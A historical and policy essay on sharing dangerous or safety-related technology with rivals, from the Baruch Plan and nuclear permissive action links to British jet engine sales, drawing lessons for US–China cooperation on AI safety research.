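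In a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July 1944, Bohr argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what concessions each would make. This is close to Kydd's later idea of a costly signal. In March 1945 Bohr warned that if the Americans waited until rival programmes were advanced, their approach might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept. He also acknowledged that control would be difficult. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his wartime view that international controllers would need access to all large technical projects, including civilian ones.

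Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 but spent much of the meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser, so Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt gave Bohr a long, friendly hearing in August. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and turned the idea down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed", insisted on the utmost secrecy, and called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and would have told the public only if that led to an understanding.

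The leaders kept their decision so secret that, after Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of it. Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for one, and Churchill sent a photocopy (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

Other insiders reached conclusions like Bohr's. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a memorandum that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, sent to Stimson eleven days after the Hyde Park meeting. Bush and Conant expected that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the science with everyone, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up international inspection. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago under James Franck wrote the Metallurgical Laboratory's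 *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), which became known as the Franck Report. The scientists argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and that without effective international control a race was certain to follow the first sign that America had the weapon.

The committee advising Stimson agreed on 21 June that Truman should raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. At Potsdam, Truman strolled over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon that he was thinking of using against Japan. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with it. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

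### Stimson's offer and the cabinet

In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam that summer, Stimson questioned whether the United States could safely share the discovery under any system of control before Russia put a promised liberal constitution into effect. By 11 September he had changed his mind. He told Truman that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that it would defeat its own purpose. He now wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly after talking to the British, and called this the most important point in his plan. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations, many of them small. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last.

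Ten days later the cabinet discussed the plan. OSTI's history calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, but the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record seven speakers agreeing with Stimson and three opposing him outright. One of the seven wanted to put off any decision for six months.

Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, made the fullest case against sharing. He feared that the United States would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped warships after the First World War and then, as he put it, slept until Japan attacked. If America gave away the bomb, he said, it might as well forget about keeping an adequate army and navy. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to keep relying on military strength. John Snyder, who favoured delay, suggested using the issue to find out how far other nations would cooperate.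 Nobody developed this idea, though it was perhaps the most useful of the day because it treated an offer as a way to learn about the rival.

Vinson was attacking a proposal that Stimson had not made. Truman told the meeting that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, pointed out afterwards that the plan did not include revealing how to make the weapon. But within a day the New York Times reported that the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*. In polls that month, some 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets, though pollsters do not seem to have asked them about a negotiated limit.

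Truman asked for written advice. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, supported Stimson and added inspection, which Stimson had left out. According to the summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Acheson thought secrecy was futile and the Soviets would react badly to America, Britain and Canada developing the bomb without them. He proposed exchanging scientific information gradually and said the first approach need not disclose anything substantial that wasn't already public.

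James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, preferred to wait. He had gone to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, instead asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little. Byrnes also had a serious objection to any deal, recorded in State Department minutes from October. He believed cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. He noted that American representatives could barely move around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected worse in Russia.

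On 3 October Truman told Congress that he would seek international arrangements to renounce the bomb, beginning with Britain and Canada. In November the three governments adopted Bush's plan to open research laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange industrial information under inspection, and finally give up atomic weapons. The governments would work through the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked this approach partly because it let him put off dealing with the Soviets directly. He took a version of the plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed that a UN commission should study the control of atomic energy.

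### An agency that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Acheson to work out what the United States should propose. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, finished their report in March. They believed inspection alone could not provide security, because inspectors at a dual-use plant would have to judge what its owner intended. They proposed instead that a UN Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. A government caught operating such a plant would be breaking the rules whatever purpose it claimed.

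Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could be treated to make it useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that, if the system collapsed, each major power would have some on its territory and no country would have lost its security by joining.

The plan combined a verified limit with a large transfer of capability technology. The United States would have to give the Authority its materials, factories and know-how in stages, and would go on making bombs until the Authority existed. In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee warned that the United States would have to disclose some information that was not generally known, some of it during the negotiations. If the Soviets later seized the plants on their soil, they could build bombs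 much sooner than they could have alone. Balancing the plants between countries, which was meant to reassure Moscow, would therefore use up much of the American lead.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch accepted much of it but insisted on penalties. The original plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the punishment could include atomic attack. Baruch also left most mining and refining to private industry and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the Authority could ensure that nobody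 else could build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, which reversed the order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Destroyed last | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checks on compliance | A strong international authority | A committee under the Security Council |
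| Punishment | Penalties with no veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
| Who loses if the deal collapses halfway | The Soviet Union | The United States |

If the deal had collapsed after the first steps of Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have revealed where their uranium and atomic plants were, while the Americans would still have had their bombs and would have had better targets for them. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe call the sequence a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped partway and lost little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure what the Soviets were building in secret. American scientists would still have known how to make more, but a Soviet government that already had a few hidden bombs would have had a head start.

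Most of the public argument was about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless strategically, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war, with or without a vote. The veto mattered more politically. When the UN commission voted on Baruch's proposals in December 1946, ten members supported them and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could count on only one other vote out of twelve, so it had good reason not to let a majority decide its punishment.

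The two sides might have taken turns making concessions, as Jervis later recommended for bargains between distrustful states. In November 1945 Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, suggested that Truman could announce a halt to bomb production at a suitable point in the talks and store the material for use in power stations. This would have been a concession that left the United States armed. But the Americans made no such concession before the vote. They kept producing bombs, and in July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, they exploded the first of two test bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

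The Soviet position shifted somewhat that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines telegrams between Stalin and Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that his country looked as if it opposed the whole idea of verification. A few weeks later Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviets had a veto. Holloway cautions that the two men's attention to detail does not show that either thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so.

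The talks continued without agreement. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Just under four years earlier, Stimson had estimated that this would probably take at least four years. By the time of the test, the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

### Was there a missed chance?

People who believe the West missed a chance to share control cite how the Soviet government learned about the bomb. Its allies hid the project throughout the war, told Stalin about it in an aside, and dropped the bomb thirteen days later. Byrnes then tried to use it as a bargaining counter. Bohr had predicted that a late approach would look like coercion, and a frightened Soviet government could easily have seen it that way. Some contemporaries already thought the best moment had passed. *Pages 65-66 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's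 Files* (2023) summarises a letter in which the Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, regretted that the United States had not approached friendly nations immediately after using the bomb.

Sceptics reply that an official announcement would have told Stalin little, because Soviet agents, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had reported on the bomb project during the war. Holloway also notes that in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb.

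The espionage is weaker evidence against a missed chance than it first appears. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much Stalin knew, so they would have believed they were giving up something valuable by telling him. Stalin knew that they did not know, so he would have had some reason to think the gesture sincere. Their silence showed him that his allies were keeping a secret from him, and it gained them little. Still, he might not have been impressed if they had told him. In November 1945 his secret police chief reported in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (Beria, 1945) that he had sent a team to Denmark because Bohr was known to support the international exchange of scientific work. Beria evidently treated openness as an opportunity for spying.

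The date of the Soviet crash programme counts against Stimson's proposal more than Bohr's. By September 1945 Stalin had committed money and people to the bomb, and an American offer would have had to persuade him to stop. In 1944 the Soviet project was much smaller. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the use of the bomb against Japan sped it up, which suggests that American actions affected its pace. But the project's smaller size in 1944 doesn't show that Stalin was willing to do without the weapon, and he might have ordered the same effort as soon as he was sure a bomb would work.

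Gromyko's opinion deserves some weight because he took part in the negotiations, though he was recalling them long afterward. The reason he gave was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A convincing American offer might have mattered if that belief helped drive Stalin's decision, but it would not have if Stalin wanted the bomb regardless of what Truman did.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay co-written by former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, makes the sceptical case more broadly, claiming that no great power has ever gone without a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. On that view, Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that permanently left the Soviet Union without a bomb. His rejection of Baruch's plan is weak evidence for this, however, because a government that mainly wanted security could also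 have rejected those terms.

A smaller success, of the kind Stimson hoped for, is easier to imagine. Earlier and franker talks might have made both governments less suspicious and slowed their later build-up, even with a Soviet bomb in 1949. Soviet archives provide strong evidence against Stalin's willingness to renounce the weapon, but much less evidence about whether talks could have had these smaller effects. Disputes over Eastern Europe would have remained, and may have been enough by themselves to start the Cold War.

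### Lessons from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a more tactful negotiator than Baruch would probably not have saved the talks in 1946. Their conclusion leaves open what would have happened if Roosevelt had accepted Bohr's advice in 1944, when fewer of those causes were present.

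Zaidi and Dafoe were more struck by how far such a radical idea got. The United States, the only country with the bomb, officially proposed to hand it to an international body. The idea gained support partly because the war had just shown what the bomb could do to a city, and because scientists who had built it campaigned for international control. But much of the support was shallow or cynical. Byrnes came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope for international control and was negotiating for propaganda value. They think the Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. A rival that receives a generous proposal therefore has to judge whether the people who made it still want it to succeed.

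Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy played an important and perhaps harmful role. Because of it, Bohr lost access to the White House once Roosevelt and Churchill came to distrust him, and Stimson had no copy of his own government's policy. Secrecy probably delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, since building one required industrial know-how as well as theory. The delay cannot have been very long, because the Soviets tested a bomb at the earliest date Stimson had thought likely.

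Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this history is a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend learning more from how decision-makers handled information and formed their beliefs than from the plan's failure. They also had far more American than Soviet material, which may make American mistakes look more important than they were.

Zaidi and Dafoe intend their study to help people thinking about AI, but they list several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear tests and supply chains are also easier to monitor than AI development. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI stop being useful. A nuclear power could therefore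 eventually feel secure with a smaller arsenal than its rival's, while a government that accepts second place in AI may fear falling further behind.

Nobody made a sincere offer early on, so we cannot know from this case whether one would have calmed the race. Truman offered Stalin nothing at Potsdam, and by the time Baruch spoke, both sides had largely stopped expecting an agreement. The Americans never tried even the first stage of Bush's plan on its own, in which both sides would have opened their research laboratories to foreign scientists. They could have proposed this without revealing how to build a bomb, and they would have learned something from a Soviet refusal, though perhaps only that Stalin feared foreign visitors.

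## Sharing safety technology with a rival, from nuclear locks to AI

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped trying to share control of nuclear weapons. Each had its own arsenal, and a war could start by mistake, perhaps because a single officer acted without orders. Each government therefore had a reason to want better locks on its rival's weapons as well as its own. American engineers had recently developed such a lock, the permissive action link (PAL).

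In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied what the United States did with this lock and with later safety technology. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare two periods when Americans helped another nuclear power make its weapons safer with two when they held back.

| Country | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The concept of an early PAL | Shared |
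| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld |

### Why the first lock was easy to share

The idea of the PAL reached the Soviets through a public speech, the Pugwash conference (where scientists from both blocs met informally) and direct contacts. Early PALs were simple enough that a competent engineer who understood the principle could design one, so the Americans did not have to hand over a lock.

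The Soviets did not need to trust the Americans much. They could ignore the idea or build the locks themselves, so they had no reason to fear an American device with a hidden way to disable their weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American hints mattered, since a government worried about its own generals could have thought of a coded lock without help.

Later safety devices are much harder to pass on. Engineers build them into the weapon, so anyone teaching the method has to discuss how warheads work. Much of the skill is also tacit, so specialists from the two countries have to work side by side. Ding argues that each side then fears revealing too much about its own weapons, and that the two will go ahead only if earlier contact between their specialists has built some trust. On his account, American and Russian specialists had that history in the 1990s, but the Americans had had too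 little contact with specialists in China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from these cases and recommends that American AI safety experts get to know their Chinese counterparts now, in case the two countries need to cooperate later.

Four cases with a single donor cannot rule out other explanations. The recipients differed in legal status. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to help countries without nuclear weapons build them, and it counts any country that first tested a bomb after 1966 as having none. China first tested in 1964 and Pakistan in 1998, so the treaty was a more serious obstacle to helping Pakistan. The recipients also differed in how much they could learn, as the Russian and Chinese cases help show.

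### Russia after the Soviet collapse

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1992, months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the heads of American weapons laboratories began visiting their Russian counterparts and set up joint scientific work. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which Ding studied, started two years later and dealt with the weapons themselves. His theory predicts this order, in which contact comes before work on sensitive matters.

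Congress had meanwhile created the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to help Russia and other former Soviet states secure their weapons, materials and experts. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, credit Nunn-Lugar and the laboratory programme with reducing the dangers from scattered weapons, badly guarded nuclear material and underemployed weapons scientists. Much of the Nunn-Lugar work required money and equipment and could go ahead without anyone explaining how a warhead works, so it depended less on the kind of trust Ding describes.

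Russia was an unusually willing partner. It was nearly bankrupt, and both governments feared what might happen to its weapons. The two countries' scientists also met as equals. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, notes that the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, whereas China had conducted about 45. The Americans could discuss warheads with Russians who already knew how to build good ones, but in similar talks with China, the Chinese would have done most of the learning. These differences could explain the American decisions about as well as the history of contact does.

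### The laboratories and China

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and championed the exchanges with China, so he has a stake in how people judge them. He also saw far more of the Chinese programme than most outsiders did, and his account complicates Ding's.

China asked for PALs well before the period that Ding covers. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with the locks. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal reason looks weak, since China was already a nuclear power under the treaty. The officials could also have shared only the basic principle, which would have required little trust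 and which Americans had shared with Moscow twenty years earlier. Their refusal suggests that even technology that is easy to share may not be shared if officials are unwilling.

Contact with China then grew for more than a decade. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites, even though the Chinese knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. The Chinese later asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused. From what they learned on such visits, Los Alamos staff concluded in 1994 that Chinese engineers had designed their weapons to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard meant to ensure that an accidental explosion at one point in a warhead's conventional explosive does not produce a significant nuclear yield. The staff also suspected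 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

Hecker took four colleagues to the Chinese weapons academy at Mianyang that October, and his hosts expressed interest in working together on weapons safety. He recommended starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Many in Washington feared espionage and worried about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The main result was a week-long demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

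This work was useful, but it didn't reach most of the people Hecker had wanted to reach. A former head of the academy later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees dealt with such matters. The others mainly looked after warheads, and they wanted joint research in fundamental science. The United States offered only what it considered safe, and so lost most of its contact with the scientists whose trust it would have needed to discuss anything more sensitive.

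### The Cox Report

The programme ended in 1999 because of a spying scandal. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It then took up evidence from a Chinese informant that China had obtained details of the W-88, one of the most advanced American warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's best thermonuclear weapons. According to Brandt and Hecker, the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence. American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories.

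A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work by showing which approaches were worth pursuing. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also warned against cutting off scientific contacts, because they might help with weapons safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

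The scandal also hurt the Chinese scientists who had favoured contact. Many people in China believed the Cox Report, and even relatives of the country's nuclear pioneers thought the pioneers' achievements were stolen. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchanges, the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Cooperation resumed with China's civilian nuclear institutes, and before the 2008 Olympics it improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. The weapons academy mostly stayed out, but it continued the exchanges with Russian weapons institutes that had begun by 1993. Those exchanges seem to have covered science relevant to weapons and very little of the safety and security work that Americans cared about.

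Hecker believes that American help greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits that he does not know how much of it reached the military ones, because the Americans lost their connection to them. In defending the exchanges more broadly, he argues that China wanted to learn how Americans organised research more than it wanted particular secrets, and that its weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, as a modern system of laboratories. If he is right, the visits may have strengthened a rival's weapons programme even though nobody gave away anything classified. China learned similar lessons from returning students and published research, so the visits probably contributed only a small part of this effect, but a security check for leaked documents alone would miss that contribution.

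China's nuclear tests in the mid-1990s advanced both the safety and the capability of its weapons. In October 1994, while Hecker's group was at Mianyang, the academy was conducting a test at Lop Nur without telling its guests. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the programme Hecker cites, reports that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. The last test in the series, in 1996, demonstrated explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese had told their visitors that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, which was true, but the tests also made the weapons smaller and lighter.

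### Safer weapons, higher readiness

According to RAND, American policymakers had a different worry about Pakistan. They feared that better control over launches would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing risk overall. Storing warheads away from missiles gives a country some protection against accidents and rogue officers, but a country with good locks has less reason to keep the two apart. Risk compensation of this kind also appeared in the models of technology races.

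Whether the danger grows depends on how many more weapons are put on alert. If a lock removes nine-tenths of the risk of unauthorised use from each weapon on alert, its owner would have to put more than ten times as many on alert before the total risk increased. But this calculation leaves out launches authorised by mistake. A coded lock cannot stop a leader from ordering a launch in response to a false alarm, and having weapons ready to fire makes that error easier to commit.

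The reply is that governments put weapons on alert for their own reasons, especially in a crisis, whether or not the weapons have locks. Refusing to share the technology may then leave the weapons ready and unlocked. The Chinese case gives this some support. The United States never provided PALs, yet Hecker describes China as moving towards a larger missile force with greater readiness. However, China improved the safety of its warheads in the 1990s and may have had Russian help with locks, so its leaders may have accepted higher readiness partly because their weapons had become safer. The reply is most convincing for a country that has already decided to keep weapons on alert. The American worry about Pakistan was reasonable for a country that is still undecided.

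### Did any of this slow the build-up?

These transfers all aimed to prevent accidents, theft or unauthorised use. None limited how many weapons either side could have, and there is little sign that they slowed any country's buildup. After the idea of the PAL reached Moscow, the Soviet arsenal kept growing to about 41,000 weapons, well above the American peak of about 31,000 in the mid-1960s.

The Russian arsenal shrank after the Cold War, to about 5,450 weapons by January 2026. The end of the confrontation, arms treaties and Russia's lack of money are enough to explain most of the reduction. Nunn-Lugar contributed more directly than the locks did, because it also paid for dismantling missiles and other launchers. It mostly helped former Soviet governments carry out cuts they had already accepted, though some of those cuts might have been slower without the money.

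For decades China kept a few hundred nuclear weapons at most, but it may now have about 600, and the American government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth began long after the laboratory exchanges ended, so the Cox Report can hardly have been its main cause. It also overlapped with workshops from 2014 to 2020 in which American and Chinese specialists discussed nuclear terrorism and North Korea. Hecker thinks contact between the weapons laboratories could have prepared the way for official arms control talks. That is possible, but he also cites a review by Brad Roberts of similar semi-official dialogues with China. Roberts found that they improved each side's understanding of the other but did not produce lasting changes in policy or reduce mistrust much.

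The Joint Verification Experiment is more likely than the locks to have influenced the arms race. Bucknall and colleagues say that such joint work on checking nuclear limits helped arms control agreements progress. Research on verification can lead to limits on weapons because it makes cheating easier to detect, while a lock gives a government no reason to reduce its arsenal.

### Which AI safety research is risky to share

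Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they considered whether the work could make AI systems more capable, either everywhere or mainly in the rival's country. They also considered whether it could expose secrets or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by putting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software.

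Verification came out well because it mostly checks existing claims. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model is unlikely to improve anyone's models. A check can confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data without revealing anything else about it. But mathematical proofs about how a system behaves may uncover properties that its developers did not know about. Checks built into chips may also require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see how the site protects itself.

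A partner could also sabotage the checking method in order to cheat later without being detected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This makes sabotage harder to hide, though it helps less if the flaw is in the hardware.

Shared protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer should do when a model passes a danger threshold. They were judged favourably because they mostly record what both sides already know, and because each government can agree to an outcome without revealing how it will achieve it. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations pushed favourable standards through an international body, then used trade rules to enforce them on foreign companies in China, though the researchers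 consider this kind of abuse an exception.

Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and research software, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. The risk varies, though, since a general program for organising tests reveals few secrets. Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) can be more sensitive still. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, testers need to know what a dangerous answer looks like, and governments have good reason to keep that knowledge from a rival.

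This ranking covers only risks, because Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of each area for later research. An area can therefore score well just because it involves doing very little. That is a bigger concern for protocols than for verification, which could support an agreement that rivals would otherwise be afraid to sign.

### Should governments avoid technical work?

RAND is more cautious. It advises American officials to prefer topics such as risk management and incident reporting, and suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, because safety research can strengthen a rival. Training a model on human ratings, for example, can make it follow Communist Party ideology as readily as American values. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to show that they are safe, has occasionally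 inspired more efficient designs, and these would especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

RAND also considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. It grants that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress speeds up. That is a fair answer for unpublished methods, but a much weaker one for the large body of safety research that is already public.

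Incident reporting is a good example of the cooperation RAND prefers. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it, so American officials could learn from China's experience while giving away almost nothing. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend work on common definitions of incidents, and they largely agree with RAND about protocols in general.

They differ over verification. RAND's examples of dangerous technical work are all methods for training, testing or understanding models, and its argument is strong for those but much weaker for a device that reports how many chips are running. If governments avoided all technical work, they could agree on rules but would have no new means of checking them, and a frightened rival might reasonably ignore rules that nobody can check. Incident reports may prevent a repeated accident, but neither side can learn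 from them whether the other is preparing to race ahead.

### What resembles a lock

The early PAL was easy to share because people could pass it on as an idea and because it did not make a bomb more powerful. Few AI safety methods have both features.

| | Adds little to capability | Can add to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Can travel as an idea | Definitions of incidents, danger thresholds, ways of labelling AI-generated content | Training on human ratings, published discoveries about how models work |
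| Needs close contact or secret knowledge | Checks on chips and data centres, protection for a developer's models | Joint weapons-related tests, shared computing clusters |

The methods in the top left of the table are the most similar to early permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, and governments could share them now with little risk. Training on human ratings is a misleading parallel because it also makes models more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

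Checks on chips resemble the later PALs. They add little to what a model can do, but the engineers who design them may have to explain how their own hardware works and where it is vulnerable. By Ding's reasoning, American and Chinese engineers would need to know each other fairly well before sharing such details. Even that might not be enough, because years of friendly visits did not protect the exchange programme with China once Congress came to see it as a source of leaks.

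Brandt and Hecker describe a more modest way to begin. In workshops that started in 2014, the two sides largely avoided intellectual property disputes by studying possible attacks and what a security system would have to do, and left each country to build its own system. They recognised that China could by then make whatever equipment it considered essential. AI specialists could likewise agree on what a chip-monitoring system must detect. Some of the designs that Bucknall and colleagues mention do not depend on the details of a particular chip, so engineers could test those together before either side had to reveal anything about the hardware used for its best models.

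## Giving a rival technology that adds to its power

Governments have sometimes sold or promised their rivals technology far more useful in war than a coded lock. They hoped for better relations, but usually they also wanted export earnings. Britain had both motives when it sold jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

### British jet engines, 1946 to 1948

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. Britain refused the manufacturing rights. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for some months on security grounds, but issued it under Soviet pressure. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the next government, told Parliament that Britain sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents between December 1946 and January 1948 (Hansard, 1953).

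Britain was in debt and needed exports. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* adds that Moscow had threatened to worsen relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was not alarmed, because Rolls-Royce was already working on stronger engines and expected to stay several steps ahead. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years, and at one meeting he burst out, "How mad we are!"

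Ministers later defended the sale on narrower grounds. According to Hansard (1948), the Minister of Supply told critics that none of the engines was on the secret list. Hansard also records that his deputy said two weeks later that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time. Neither man claimed to have obtained a promise about military use.

Soviet engineers took the engines apart and redrew them in metric units. They had more trouble finding a substitute for a British alloy that kept its strength at high temperatures. By July 1948 they had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene engine, and in October 1949 the plane reached Soviet squadrons, powered by an almost exact copy of the engine. This was less than three years after the first delivery, so even Bevin had been slightly optimistic. In the Korean War the MiG-15 outclassed every American aircraft except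 the F-86. Parts captured there confirmed that the engines were copies, and Hansard (1951) notes that the Soviets had modified some of them to give more thrust.

A reasonable estimate is that the sale saved the Soviets two years on the fighter engine, though three is possible. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply, put the figure at about two years in Hansard (1953). Low gave matching figures, a British lead of about five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949. Both men were Conservatives attacking a Labour decision, which gave them a motive to exaggerate, and neither explained how the experts had reached the estimate. Later Soviet work gives a rough upper limit. In May 1954 the Soviets displayed large bombers with powerful engines of a different, more efficient type, which they had developed without a Western model. They would therefore probably have had a good engine of their own within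 five years of the MiG-15's entry into service, unless copying the Nene taught them much of what they needed for the later one.

A two-year delay would have mattered because the Korean War, which lasted from June 1950 to July 1953, began during that period. The first MiG-15 squadrons would have formed in the autumn of 1951, and large numbers would have come later. American bombers would have faced much weaker opposition for at least the first year of the war.

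Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour minister at the time of the sale, replied that the Soviets could have got the information anyway from sources under their control. Low answered that they had instead copied the engines they bought. George Wigg, a Labour MP, had consulted engineers who said that the real secret was manufacturing know-how, which a buyer could not get from the engine itself. That turned out to be wrong. Lacking this know-how slows a copier down, but a country with a capable aircraft industry can work out much of it from a good example.

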